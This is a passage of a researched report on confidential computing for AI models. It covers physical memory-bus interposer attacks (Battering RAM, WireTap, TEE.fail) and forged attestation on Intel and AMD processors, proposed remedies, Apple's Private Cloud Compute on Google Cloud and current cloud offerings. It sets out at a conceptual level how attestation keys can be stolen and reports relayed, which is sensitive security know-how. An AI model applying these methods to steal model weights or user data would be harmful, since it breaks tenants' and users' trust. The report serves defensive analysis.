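Intel responded to Battering RAM and WireTap by saying that its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, citing a 2021 technical paper in which it had already said so. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. After TEE.fail, Intel repeated that such attacks were out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

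In the chipmakers' defense, they published these exclusions years before the attacks and designed the server versions of their technology for data centers, where guards, locks and cameras are supposed to keep attackers away from the machines. Fully protecting a terabyte of memory would be expensive, and most customers are probably more worried about hackers than about their provider's technicians.

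The researchers reply that many applications adopt the technology precisely because they want to avoid trusting the operator, even though its physical protection depends on the operator. They advise, "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." A customer could easily miss this, because the limit on physical protection appears in a table in a technical paper, where most buyers would not look. The abstract of a May 2026 talk on the Battering RAM work, TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), describes confidential computing as a technology that promises protection against physical threats such as bus snooping, which is what an interposer does.

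Many of the researchers' examples come from blockchain networks, where anyone can join with a machine at home and stands to gain from cheating. The attack is less likely at Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have contracts and reputations to lose. But a lab that trusts a provider for these reasons is relying on it to behave well, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary. This is essentially why Schneier objects to leaving physical attacks out.

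The missing CVE could matter because many companies use CVE lists to decide what to fix, and the people who choose which processors to trust may never hear of a weakness that isn't listed.

### Inside the GPU's package

An interposer cannot reach the GPU's own memory. An attacker would have to open the package while the GPU was still working, because its memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Gu and colleagues think opening the package would quite likely destroy the chip.

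The risk of ruining a GPU protects the weights inside it, but that risk would matter less to an attacker who wanted the identity key that NVIDIA fuses into each card. The key is permanent, so the attacker could work on a switched-off GPU for as long as necessary, and a provider with thousands of GPUs can afford to lose some. A provider that extracted the key could presumably sign false GPU reports until NVIDIA found out and revoked the card's certificate. None of the three attacks of 2025 involved extracting this key, and TEE.fail did not need it because a relayed report served the same purpose.

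Attackers will probably stick to targeting main memory for now. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) judges that attacks on memory generally require less of the attacker than fault injection, which means disturbing a chip so that it makes an error the attacker can exploit. Opening a modern GPU package without destroying it is probably harder than either.

On eight-GPU H100 servers, an attacker could also try to record the NVLink traffic between GPUs, which is unencrypted and can be reached without opening a GPU package. The recording would contain the GPUs' intermediate results. The attacker would have to capture data from links that carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, and neither of the two teams behind the three attacks tried this.

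### One server or thousands

A provider would need an interposer in every server to read all of a large tenant's CVMs directly. Technicians would have to open each machine to install one, other staff would probably notice, and the tenant might wonder why so many servers were going offline. Even at WireTap's 45 minutes per key, attacking a thousand servers one after another would take 750 hours, or about a month without a break, not counting installation.

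Forging attestation reports takes far less effort, and few people would need to know about it. The provider can extract a key from one server that no tenant has ever used, in a room where nobody else works, and use the key to sign reports for other machines.

Physical attacks are a much greater danger to a secret model than to the privacy of its users as a whole. Suppose that a lab runs its model on a thousand servers, and the provider replaces one of them with an unprotected machine. If the lab spreads its users evenly, the provider sees about one prompt in a thousand. To read every prompt, the provider would have to replace all the servers, and if they all used the same stolen key, a lab that kept records would notice that a thousand supposedly different machines shared one identity. But the provider needs only one unprotected machine to get the weights, because the key server gives it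 the same data key as the others.

An attacker need not be acting for the company. KU Leuven mentions maintenance staff and state surveillance among the ways an attacker might get to a server. A technician who steals a model to sell it, or who obeys a secret government order, needs the same brief access to one machine and, at these prices, could afford the attack.

The TEE.fail researchers knew of no use of the attack outside a laboratory. That is mildly reassuring, but a successful attack would be hard to detect. According to KU Leuven, Battering RAM leaves no trace, and a report signed with a stolen key passes the same checks as a real one. Intel can revoke a key once it learns of the theft, but it has no reason to look for a theft if every report passes the checks.

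### What changed in 2026

Neither chipmaker has a patch that would remove the weakness from existing processors. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update could not change the memory encryption engine, and expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future. The reference list of *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists both TEE.fail and Battering RAM as papers at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference.

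Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and its Xeon 6 models with performance cores have a memory encryption mode with integrity protection, which Intel says can help against attacks that use memory aliases, such as Battering RAM. It should do little against TEE.fail, which changes nothing in memory and only needs the same data to encrypt to the same ciphertext each time. Other responses try to verify where a machine is and who holds it, without changing the encryption.

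Researchers have also forged attestations on AMD processors, and did so without an interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes an attack on AMD's Zen 3 server processors, known as Milan. The researchers first used a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run their own code on AMD's secure processor, the small processor that manages SEV-SNP. They then exploited weak access controls on the chip's permanent storage to read the secret seed of its attestation key.

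AMD derives that key from the seed and the installed firmware version, so a machine with old firmware cannot sign as an updated one. But someone who has the seed can calculate the key for any version. A provider with the seed could therefore use software alone to do on Milan what TEE.fail did on Intel's processors, and a tenant could not exclude the attacker by requiring newer firmware. The attack applies to Milan and may not work on later generations, whose firmware and hardware differ.

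None of this work involved NVIDIA's own CPUs. Grace does not support confidential computing, but Vera does. Vera could share the weakness of Intel's and AMD's processors if its memory is outside the processor's package, where an interposer might fit, and if encrypting the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Because NVIDIA makes both the CPU and the GPU, it could tie their attestation reports together, but that would not protect a tenant if someone extracted the CPU's signing key.

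## Can a tenant be assured that nobody tampers with the machine?

A tenant can use attestation to check what a machine is running, but not who can open the server. The memory attacks of 2025 made this gap a practical problem, and researchers and companies have since proposed several remedies. Most make it harder for a stranger to misuse a machine, but far fewer would hinder the provider, which controls the building, the servers and the staff.

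### A second report from the data center

An attestation report looks the same whether the machine is in a guarded data center or a basement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example. Google publishes the start-up firmware for its CVMs, so anyone with a suitable Intel server could run it at home and produce a report that looked exactly like one from Google's cloud.

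*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called Data Center Execution Assurance, which adds a second signed report to the CPU's. Most of the researchers work at Flashbots, a company that runs blockchain services in CVMs. The second report comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the server that records hashes of the software loaded at start-up. The cloud provider certifies the TPM's identity key, so the TPM's signature ties the machine to that provider.

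It works like this on a server that a customer rents without the provider's host software:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the firmware, the host operating system and the program that gives the CVM a virtual TPM. The physical TPM stores the hashes.
2. The TPM locks the key that signs its reports, so that the key works only if the server started with the approved software.
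3. The CVM puts a hash of the matching public key into its CPU report.
4. The tenant sends a fresh challenge and gets both reports back. It checks the signatures, the challenge and the hash, then compares the start-up measurements that appear in both reports.

Suppose a stranger runs the CVM at home and forwards the TPM requests to a server rented from Google. The TPM then signs with a different key from the one whose hash is in the CPU report, so the check fails. Forwarding the requests may also make the replies noticeably slow.

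The design also gives the tenant evidence about the hypervisor, which ordinary attestation leaves out. This matters because many software attacks require a modified hypervisor. But the evidence is strong only on servers without the provider's host software. On an ordinary cloud VM, the provider runs the virtual TPM and issues its certificate, and the researchers accept that the guarantee then depends on the provider's integrity.

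In both cases, they trust the provider not to tamper with the hardware. They argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue from a physical attack than it could gain, and treat the data center as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party". The design can therefore expose an impostor posing as a cloud provider, but not a provider that attacks its own tenant, because the provider would still certify the TPM in the server it was attacking.

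This is still useful to people who don't choose the provider themselves. A lab's users don't know where it rented its machines, and a lab that rents through a small reseller may not know either.

The researchers also assume that nobody can forge the CPU's signature, but TEE.fail made such forgery possible. Someone with a stolen Intel key could probably rent a real cloud machine, obtain its TPM report and sign a false CPU report to match. The prototype runs on Intel servers in Google Cloud. AMD's processors lack the run-time measurement registers that the comparison needs.

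### Certificates of ownership

In response to Battering RAM and WireTap, Intel suggested that machine owners could show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold. Customers could then decide whether they trust that owner's physical security.

Intel has since developed this into Platform Ownership Endorsements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft for the IETF, describes them. An Intel server creates an identifier when it first starts and includes it in its attestation evidence. The provider signs a statement that it owns the machine with this identifier, and the tenant checks that the two identifiers match. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier, so a provider that sells a server can reset it so that the old statements no longer match.

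Google already offers a simpler version. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry of the company's Intel hosts, listed by a permanent identifier in each CPU's certificate. In Google's example, the entry contains only a location, "us-central1", and the date in February 2026 when Google last renewed the host's attestation certificates. The CPU report also includes a hash of the tenant's project, zone and VM number, so a tenant can tell that the report came from its own VM. Flashbots has added the check to its verification software, though it would prefer Intel's scheme because any hosting company could adopt it.

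These lists protect against stolen keys better than the TPM does. A stolen Intel key comes with a certificate that identifies the server it came from, so a key taken from a server in someone's basement would fail Google's check, but one taken from a Google server would pass wherever the thief used it.

A statement of ownership can also remain valid after it stops being true. Statements made with Intel's tool last five years by default. Bronk and colleagues advise shorter periods but define no way to revoke a single statement before it expires, although a provider can revoke the certificate that signed it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that a dishonest data center operator could remove a server from the building without resetting it, and the server would still pass the check. The same would be true of a stolen server.

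Ownership certificates take little work to issue, since a provider only has to keep an accurate inventory and sign it, and Intel's tools are free. As of the Ritual employee's post, nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP. But the provider issues the certificate, and Flashbots' *Mind the Gap*, a longer version of the same paper, acknowledges that a malicious provider could carry out physical attacks itself. It could do so on a server that it truthfully lists as its own.

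### Locating a GPU by timing

A tenant can also try to locate a machine without any statement from the provider. Alpay and Alpay (2026) did this for rented GPUs using two kinds of timing measurements in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*.

The researchers first identified the GPU. Their program measured how long each computing unit took to read different regions of the GPU's memory, which gives a pattern that depends on the chip. On an RTX 5090, a consumer card, the pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. The program could always tell this card from an RTX PRO 6000, but these are different products. The researchers rely on earlier studies for evidence that two chips of the same model can be told apart.

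They then measured how long signals took to travel between the server and devices at known places on the internet. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly two thirds of the speed of light, about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of *t* seconds means that the server is at most

distance = ½ × *t* × 200,000 km

away. The quickest round trip to a server with a B200 took 0.79 milliseconds, so the server had to be within 79 kilometres of that device. After discarding one device with an impossible result, the researchers combined the other 168 and placed the server within 44 kilometres of its claimed data center. They also ruled out 11 other sites. A coarser test, with 30 devices and a server in Bulgaria, could not rule out Reykjavik.

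A provider can delay a reply but cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Timing can therefore show that a machine is near a place, but not that it is far away. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the provider can also block the test or cut the power.

The method is cheap, needs no cooperation from the chipmaker, and could catch a provider that swapped the GPU for a cheaper model or moved the work to another country. It does not protect against a memory interposer, because a technician's workbench may be in the same building as the tenant's server, and even a laboratory across town would fall within 44 kilometres. It also would not reliably expose the relay attack in TEE.fail, because the provider could run the timing program on the same real GPU that supplied the attestation report.

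### Changes to the hardware

Hardware remedies don't require the tenant to believe anything the provider says about itself. The table lists the main ones.

| Change | Physical attacks it would answer | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding the GPU to the CVM | Recording or altering PCIe traffic; substituting another GPU | New CPUs, GPUs, firmware and drivers, though transfers may get faster | CPU support exists on Intel's Xeon 6; NVIDIA's driver did not yet use it on the B200 in June 2026 |
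| An authentication tag for memory | Altering memory, including some attacks that redirect addresses | A check on every read | Available on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 with performance cores |
| A tag and a counter for every block of memory | Recording, altering and replaying memory traffic | About 250 gigabytes per terabyte, plus slower memory | Not in Intel's or AMD's current server processors |
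| Keys that a chip regenerates from its own physical variations | Reading a stored key out of an opened chip | Years of research and new chips | Research |

TDISP, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol, is the standard for binding a device to a CVM. It comes from the industry group that maintains PCIe. Intel calls its CPU-side version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. NVIDIA plans to replace its staging buffer with this method. With TDISP, the hypervisor never receives the keys for the PCIe link, and the CVM checks the GPU's configuration as well as its identity. AMD expects transfers to be faster because the GPU can access private memory directly.

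The software has taken longer than the chips. Intel expected the necessary host software for Xeon 6 to arrive later in 2025. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft said TDX Connect was in early development for Azure and gave no date.

Device binding gives an honest CVM good evidence that it is connected to the right GPU. But a remote tenant learns this only through the CPU's report, so binding the GPU does not stop the TEE.fail relay attack unless the CPU's keys are also secure.

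The weakness in main memory therefore matters more than the PCIe link. An authentication tag alone would not stop TEE.fail, which only reads memory traffic, and an attacker could put back an old block together with its old tag. A counter solves both problems, but an attacker could restore old counters too unless the processor protects them, which requires keeping at least a summary of them inside the chip. Kimi's weights would pass through the CVM on their way to the GPUs, and they take up more than a thousand times the 512 megabytes that Intel's early SGX could protect this way, although the software can load them in pieces.

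Memory encryption with counters would constrain even the provider, because its recording device would capture no ciphertext that the provider could match. A compromise with less overhead might be to apply it only to the small areas that hold signing and disk keys. That would protect the attestation keys, but Chuang and colleagues also took a key from a customer's own program, so every tenant would have to find its own secrets and move them into those areas.

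VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack encrypts every bus, and suggests that customers can now verify their providers cryptographically instead of relying on contracts. A tenant would first need to know whether Vera's main memory encryption uses counters, which Intel's and AMD's memory encryption does not.

An attacker who opened the chip could still try to extract its permanent keys. Several research groups are working on chips that regenerate their key from tiny differences in the silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those differences. Some groups also want openly designed chips that outsiders can inspect without damaging them. According to the Ritual employee's post, the key-generating chip alone is a four-year programme, and a complete processor is further off.

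### Inspectors, seals and divided control

Until such hardware exists, a tenant has to rely on people to keep attackers away from the servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Google's data centers as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. It argues that an interposer attack there would be "loud", because someone would have to bring in equipment, fit it to a running server and collect the results, and several people would know. The argument is persuasive if the attacker is an outsider and fairly persuasive if it is a single dishonest technician, but weaker if it is the provider, which employs the guards and can send a server away for repair.

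An outside inspector could help assure tenants that nobody tampers with the machine. Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies*, suggest that an independent body certify the site and the hardware, with intrusion detection to reveal physical access, and cite Apple's practice with its own servers. A group of blockchain companies has started a similar scheme, also called Proof of Cloud, in which witnesses check individual servers and add them to a registry. zkVerify (2025), a member, describes a session in which participants used random challenges and checked the Intel reports as they came in. zkVerify said a sixth machine would follow within weeks, so the scheme was still tiny. The group also plans to use TPM reports and continuous monitoring, but neither was running, according to the forum post.

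Checking machines one at a time would be slow for a lab with a thousand servers. Inspection could also miss an attack, because TEE.fail takes only about 15 minutes, according to the Ritual employee. An inspector who arrives the next day, after the attacker has removed the device, would find an ordinary server even though the stolen key still works.

A better procedure might be to have the inspector watch a factory reset when the server is installed, and certify only the new identity. Any key stolen earlier would stop matching. After that, the server would need constant protection, such as a seal on the case or a sensor that reports when it opens. These measures are informative only if someone other than the provider controls them, because a provider that supplies the seals or relays the sensor's messages can replace a seal or hold back a warning. Technicians also routinely open servers to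 replace failed memory modules, so the inspector would have to attend repairs or accept the technician's explanation.

The tenant could instead look for a provider that doesn't control both the building and the servers. TEE.fail required attaching a device to the memory and controlling the operating system. In a conventional cloud, one company can usually do both, but different companies could run the building and the servers. The building's staff would have no passwords for the servers, and the server company's technicians could enter only under escort.

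The division has to be strict, because the building's staff would have everything they needed for an attack if they could restart a server with their own operating system. The server company could extract a key before delivering the machine, so the witnessed reset would still be necessary. The arrangement would also make repairs slower and add a second contract. An attack would require the two companies to conspire, but as with the separation of chipmaker and provider, the arrangement would not stop a government with authority over both.

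Nothing a tenant can buy today stops a provider that is willing to attack one of its own Intel servers. If the provider took a key from a registered server and signed false reports with it, the ownership certificate would still be genuine and the location still correct. Counters in the memory encryption would block this attack, but a lab that rents a server now has to rely on the provider's contract and reputation.

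## How does Apple's Private Cloud Compute run on Google's machines?

Apple is the most prominent tenant to try to hide its users' data from a large cloud provider. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple launched it in 2024 on servers with Apple chips in its own data centers. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that PCC would also run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud.

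The Google machines handle the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which a model operates other software for the user. Apple's own servers keep running alongside them, according to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026). Apple built its newest models with the technology behind Google's Gemini models. Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect whom InfoQ quotes, calls the design "the engineering solution to a business dependency problem." Apple needed Google's models and computing power but had to keep its privacy promise.

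### The layers

Apple is the tenant and Google is the provider, but Google also makes one of the security chips. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Google's side of the arrangement, and Apple's announcement covers the rest.

| Layer | Who supplies it | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| TDX | Intel | The host reading the memory of the CVMs that handle a request |
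| CC mode on Blackwell GPUs | NVIDIA | The host reading the GPU's memory or its traffic with the CPU |
| Titan chip | Google | Someone starting a server with altered firmware |
| Open-source host software | Apple and Google | A hidden change to the host that lets it spy on the CVMs |
| Approval and public logging of software | Apple | A server running secret or unapproved software receiving a request |
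| Ledger of hardware | Apple | Someone slipping an unlisted or doctored machine into the fleet |

The first two layers are the standard product. Apple says it does not rely on them alone to stop attacks from outside the CVM, including side channels. It treats the firmware and the host's operating system as software it has to trust, and therefore has to check and publish.

Publishing and measuring the host software protects against many software attacks on TDX better than encryption does. TDXRay, for example, needs a host that blocks a CVM's memory pages. A host running published software can't do this unless someone changes the software, and that change should show up in the host's measurements. Few tenants could get this arrangement, because Google had to build a special version of its host with Apple and open the code to outsiders.

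### One request from an iPhone

The best outside account of how a request travels comes from Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*. They took apart Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone, and finished their tests in March 2026, before the move to Google. Apple says its core requirements have not changed, so the route is probably much the same:

1. The phone decides whether its own model can do the job. If not, it turns to PCC without telling the user. In the researchers' tests, even summarising an email went to the cloud, and they found no setting that would keep everything on the device.
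2. The phone has to prove that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is. It has earlier identified itself to Apple and received a long-lived token. Apple signs this token "blind", without seeing its contents, so it cannot recognise the token later. The phone exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens.
3. The phone checks the attestation of the servers on offer, and looks up the measurement of their software in Apple's public log. It rejects any server whose software isn't there.
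4. The phone encrypts the request, with the long-lived token inside, and releases the key only to servers that have passed. It attaches a one-time token that anyone on the way can read.
5. A relay run by another company forwards the package. The relay knows the phone's internet address but cannot read the request.
6. A gateway checks the one-time token and lets the request through. It sees the relay's address instead of the phone's.
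7. The server decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token, runs the model and returns the answer. Its software should then delete the request.

The phone checks the server's attestation, as a lab's key server does when the lab is protecting its weights. Apple's users therefore don't have to take a company's word that the server was attested, but they do have to trust the phone's software, which also comes from Apple.

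On Google's machines, a separate CVM holds the server's attested keys and accepts no input from outside. A malicious prompt that exploited a bug in the model-serving program would therefore compromise a different CVM from the one holding the keys. Apple also runs the first step of processing each request, parsing data from the network, in a separate isolated process for that request. It restarts the shared model-serving software after a short time, so an intruder would soon have to break in again.

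If all this works, Google handles the request only as ciphertext, and the text is readable only inside the CVM and the GPU. Google can still see the timing and length of requests and answers, but not the user's IP address. It has no key that could decrypt a request or make a phone accept different software.

### Making it hard to single out one user

Standard confidential computing protects the data on a machine, but it doesn't stop an attacker from steering one person's data to a machine that the attacker has tampered with. Apple calls its defence against this "non-targetability", and its 2024 design post, *Private Cloud Compute*, lists it as a core requirement. The post also requires a ban on administrator access that would let Apple's staff get around the protection, even while repairing an outage.

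The relay and the blind tokens hide who sent a request, and Dittmar and colleagues add that the system selects servers at random. An attacker who compromised one server would therefore receive a few requests from random users. To read everything a particular person sends, the attacker would have to compromise nearly the whole fleet, which is far harder to hide.

This depends on the relay company and Apple not combining what they know. The text can also reveal who the user is, since an email usually includes names.

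Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, put these features on a four-level scale at the Confidential Computing Summit in June 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 covers ordinary cloud services that offer little more than policies. Level 1 requires a measured start-up and tamper-resistant logs. Level 2 requires public transparency, anonymous sign-in and non-targetability. Level 3 adds defences against advanced side channels and against tampering with hardware before it reaches the data center. Apple wrote the scale around its own features, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a rating.

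### Could Google cheat?

Apple runs its most sensitive cloud service in buildings it doesn't control, so the physical attacks of 2025 are the hardest test of the design. This is particularly true of TEE.fail, which let researchers forge Intel attestation reports.

Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, so nobody can quietly remove or rewrite an old entry. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also requires the software attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. InfoQ concludes that an attacker who compromised only Intel, NVIDIA or Google could not break the attestation chain, and says no other cloud customer keeps such an independent record of a provider's hardware.

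These measures should work well against outsiders. Like Google's own registry of hosts, the ledger would expose a key stolen from a machine outside the fleet. Lacking the second vendor's signature would also stop a thief who had only an Intel key, provided that the two reports are tied together so that nobody can combine a forged one with a genuine one from another machine. Apple's announcement does not describe how it ties them.

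These protections are less convincing against Google itself. Apple doesn't list which vendors attest which component, but Google's Titan chip is one of the roots of trust. If a CVM's attestation relies on Intel and Titan, Google already controls one of the two and has the physical access it would need to attack the other. The ledger wouldn't help either, because the server would be a genuine member of the fleet. But Google would risk losing a very large customer, and each server it compromised would give it only a random sample of requests. Apple is much better protected than most tenants, though it still depends partly on Google's good behaviour.

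Like other tenants, Apple also has to trust Intel and NVIDIA. Husain and Nguyen (2026) point out in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that involving more vendors makes a physical attack by any one of them harder, but adds hardware, firmware and suppliers that users must trust.

Sandhu raises the question of government requests, since Apple has fought some of these in court and Google has a different history. A demand for stored data should not produce much, because Google has only ciphertext and traffic records. An order to tamper with machines would be more dangerous, and the government could serve one on Apple as well. Apple would then have to approve a modified version of its software, and phones would refuse it unless it appeared in the public log. The log cannot stop such an order, but it makes the order hard to carry out secretly.

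### Users' data and Apple's weights

The case is much weaker evidence that a tenant can hide a model from its provider. NVIDIA describes the models as "custom-built by Apple and Google", so Google presumably already knows a good deal about them. In its announcement, Apple promises to protect user data but makes no similar promise about model weights.

The design also protects prompts better than model weights. Random routing limits what a compromised server can reveal about any one user, but a provider that wanted the weights would still only need to break into one server. A lab that wanted to keep a secret model from Google could copy Apple's host checks and hardware ledger, but non-targetability measures such as random routing would not protect the model's weights.

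### What outsiders can inspect

Apple began opening PCC to researchers in October 2024, when it published *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. It publishes the software images that its servers run, and a Virtual Research Environment that lets anyone with a suitable Mac run and test them. It also released source code for some key components, including the part that validates attestations, and offered $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws, according to SecurityWeek. For the Google version, Apple promises to publish the software and research tools in the same way, and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode through its bounty program.

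Apple does not offer reproducible builds, so outsiders cannot confirm that the published software matches its source code. Dittmar and colleagues add that the published programs lack the labels that would make machine code easier to read. Husain and Nguyen write that Apple may publish releases up to 90 days late in certain circumstances. During that delay, a phone could accept a release that no outside researcher had examined.

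Token tests by Dittmar and colleagues show why it matters whether Apple's servers run its published source code. That code checks the signature on the long-lived token, but the servers still processed a request after the researchers overwrote the signature with zeros. The researchers were also able to use a "one-time" token between two and five times and to combine tokens from different devices, although Apple's documentation says the server verifies that the tokens belong together.

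These flaws mostly affect Apple's control over who uses the service, and none of them let the researchers read anyone's request. One finding does affect privacy. Apple derives each one-time token from the long-lived token and a random value called a salt. Anyone who has all three can tell which requests came from the same device, though not whose device it is. Only the server that processes the request receives all three, so on Google Cloud the protection against this linking is only as strong as the protection of the server.

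The researchers also checked whether earlier requests influenced later answers and found no sign that they did. This is consistent with Apple's promise to keep no data, but the result would be the same if a server secretly kept a copy and never used it.

### A flaw in Apple's own software

The most serious public finding since the announcement concerns Apple's own servers. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), published by the security firm Sentry at the end of July, describes a flaw in the program that prepares a PCC server at startup. The program unpacked files without properly checking where it was putting them. In Apple's research environment, a Sentry researcher used this flaw to write files with full administrator rights, then sent the server's telemetry, including records about AI requests, to his own machine. Apple paid him $150,000 and catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-20685.

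The researcher demonstrated the flaw on Apple's Darwin operating system, not on the Google-hosted version, and he had to supply the configuration that the server loads at start-up. An ordinary iPhone user can't do that, but somebody who runs the servers might be able to. Attestation would not have caught the flaw, because the flaw was in Apple's published software. The episode also suggests that Apple's openness works, since the researcher found the flaw with tools Apple provided.

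### Approved software that learns from its users

Husain and Nguyen ask what would happen if the approved program itself kept data it shouldn't. Their example is Apple Reference Image, a feature Apple described in September 2026 for proving that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. PCC has to decrypt the raw picture to process it, and the same kind of server could use the picture to train a model.

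Researchers built a small imitation of the system with two server programs, both listed in a test log. Both programs processed a photograph and returned it, but the second also saved a gradient, the set of corrections that training would make to a model's weights. Across 27 photographs, the imitation phone accepted both programs and received identical files from them. When the researchers removed the second program from the log, the phone rejected it, which showed that the log check worked.

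A saved gradient can be as revealing as a copy of the picture. In the first layer of their network, the correction to each of a neuron's weights equals the correction to its bias (a single number) multiplied by the matching input value. If *x* is the picture, then

∇W = ∇b · x, and so x = ∇W / ∇b

The program kept about 48 kilobytes per photograph, enough to recover a 64-by-64-pixel version with an error of at most 0.00000006 per pixel value. In the test with the 27 photographs, the extra work delayed the answer by no more than about 2 milliseconds.

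Husain and Nguyen do not claim that Apple does this. They ran ordinary programs on a test machine, using a network chosen because it is easy to invert, and a researcher who read the second program would have found the hidden step. But a phone cannot check what a program does, and it accepts any program Apple has approved and logged. Users of PCC on Google Cloud are fairly well protected from Google, but they rely on Apple's good faith and on outside researchers having time to examine each release. Husain and Nguyen recommend turning off permanent storage and outgoing connections for programs that don't need them, which would be easier for outsiders to verify than Apple's intentions.

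### How far the rollout has got

Apple launched the Google version before all of its protections were in place (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). In June 2026, Apple said the service would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during the summer preview and promised an updated security guide later in the year. According to NVIDIA's announcement, Apple already uses NVIDIA GPUs for the service.

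It is unclear whether Apple has since finished. Its list of security posts had nothing newer on PCC by mid-July, and Husain and Nguyen, writing in November, still relied on the June announcement for the Google version. Neither the token tests nor the flaw that Sentry reported involved a Google-hosted server. Apple and Google have not disclosed which regions the service uses. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, on Apple's developer forum, a developer asks what users can find out about where a particular request was processed. Companies with rules on where their data may go would need Apple to answer that question.

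## Who can use confidential GPUs today, and what do they cost in speed?

Apple uses a version of Google's host software that the two companies built together. Other customers must choose from a few standard products. Of the three biggest clouds, Azure and Google Cloud offer NVIDIA's confidential computing (CC) mode, with one GPU per protected machine.

### What the clouds sell

Microsoft was the first to offer confidential GPU machines. Su's *Now in General Availability*, on NVIDIA's blog, announced Azure's confidential H100 machines, which in March 2026 were still the only confidential GPU machines Microsoft listed. Each one has an H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory, plus 40 AMD processor cores and 320 gibibytes of main memory, and customers cannot resize it later. Kimi's weights alone would fill the memory of more than six of these GPUs.

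Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* lists two types of confidential GPU machine. The A3 High pairs one H100 with an Intel CPU that uses TDX, and is available in three zones (groups of data centers). The G4 has an RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell card, and is available in 36 zones. Customers can't reserve an A3 High in advance. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, they can only wait for capacity or rent "spot" machines, which are cheaper but can be taken back by Google at short notice. Each interruption destroys the keys, so the customer has to attest a new machine and load the model again.

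The G4's CPU uses AMD's older SEV, which encrypts a VM's memory, including the GPU driver and its keys. It lacks the protection against a tampering hypervisor that SEV-SNP added. A tenant who worries that the host might tamper with the VM, and not just try to read its memory, is better off with the A3 High.

CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, announced a "Zero Trust AI Framework" in October 2026. The framework includes some existing controls, such as letting customers keep their storage keys in their own systems and approve each visit by support staff. To protect data while it is being processed, CoreWeave says only that it "intends to extend" NVIDIA's confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, starting with selected machines that customers rent whole. It expected the first servers with Rubin GPUs by the end of the year.

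| Product | GPU | CPU protection | GPUs per protected machine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure NCCads H100 v5 | H100 | SEV-SNP | One | On sale |
| Google A3 High | H100 | TDX | One | On sale, without reservations |
| Google G4 | RTX PRO 6000 | SEV | One | Preview in August 2026 |
| CoreWeave | Rubin and others | Not specified | Not specified | Planned |
| Amazon | H100, B200, B300 and others | Amazon's Nitro | No sign of CC mode | Nitro's protections are on sale |

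NVIDIA's B200 and B300 servers support eight protected GPUs with encrypted NVLink, but neither Azure nor Google lists such a machine. NVIDIA's software for confidential containers requires every GPU in a server to be in CC mode and belong to the same virtual machine, so a provider cannot split the server among several customers, which may be one commercial reason not to offer it.

### Amazon's alternative

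Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out the same GPUs but does not appear to offer CC mode. It relies on Nitro, its own system of add-in cards, a security chip and a small hypervisor. In the talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Amazon engineer Wilson (2026) explains that nobody can log in to a Nitro host because it has no remote-login program or command line. AWS also writes this restriction into its service terms, and it makes the same promise about data that customers send to a GPU. Wilson presents Nitro as the protection for AI workloads, and his slides don't mention CC mode.

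AWS (2025) introduced attestation for its virtual machines, including those with GPUs, which lets customers confirm that a machine is running a software image they built. It depends on a virtual security chip called NitroTPM, which AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists as available on its B200 and B300 machines. However, the evidence concerns the customer's own software, and Amazon's system produces it.

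In 2026, Amazon added the Nitro Isolation Engine, the code that keeps virtual machines apart, along with 330,000 lines of computer-checked mathematical proof. The proof is good evidence that the code does what Amazon claims, but it can't show a tenant that a particular server is running that code, and Amazon could install something else.

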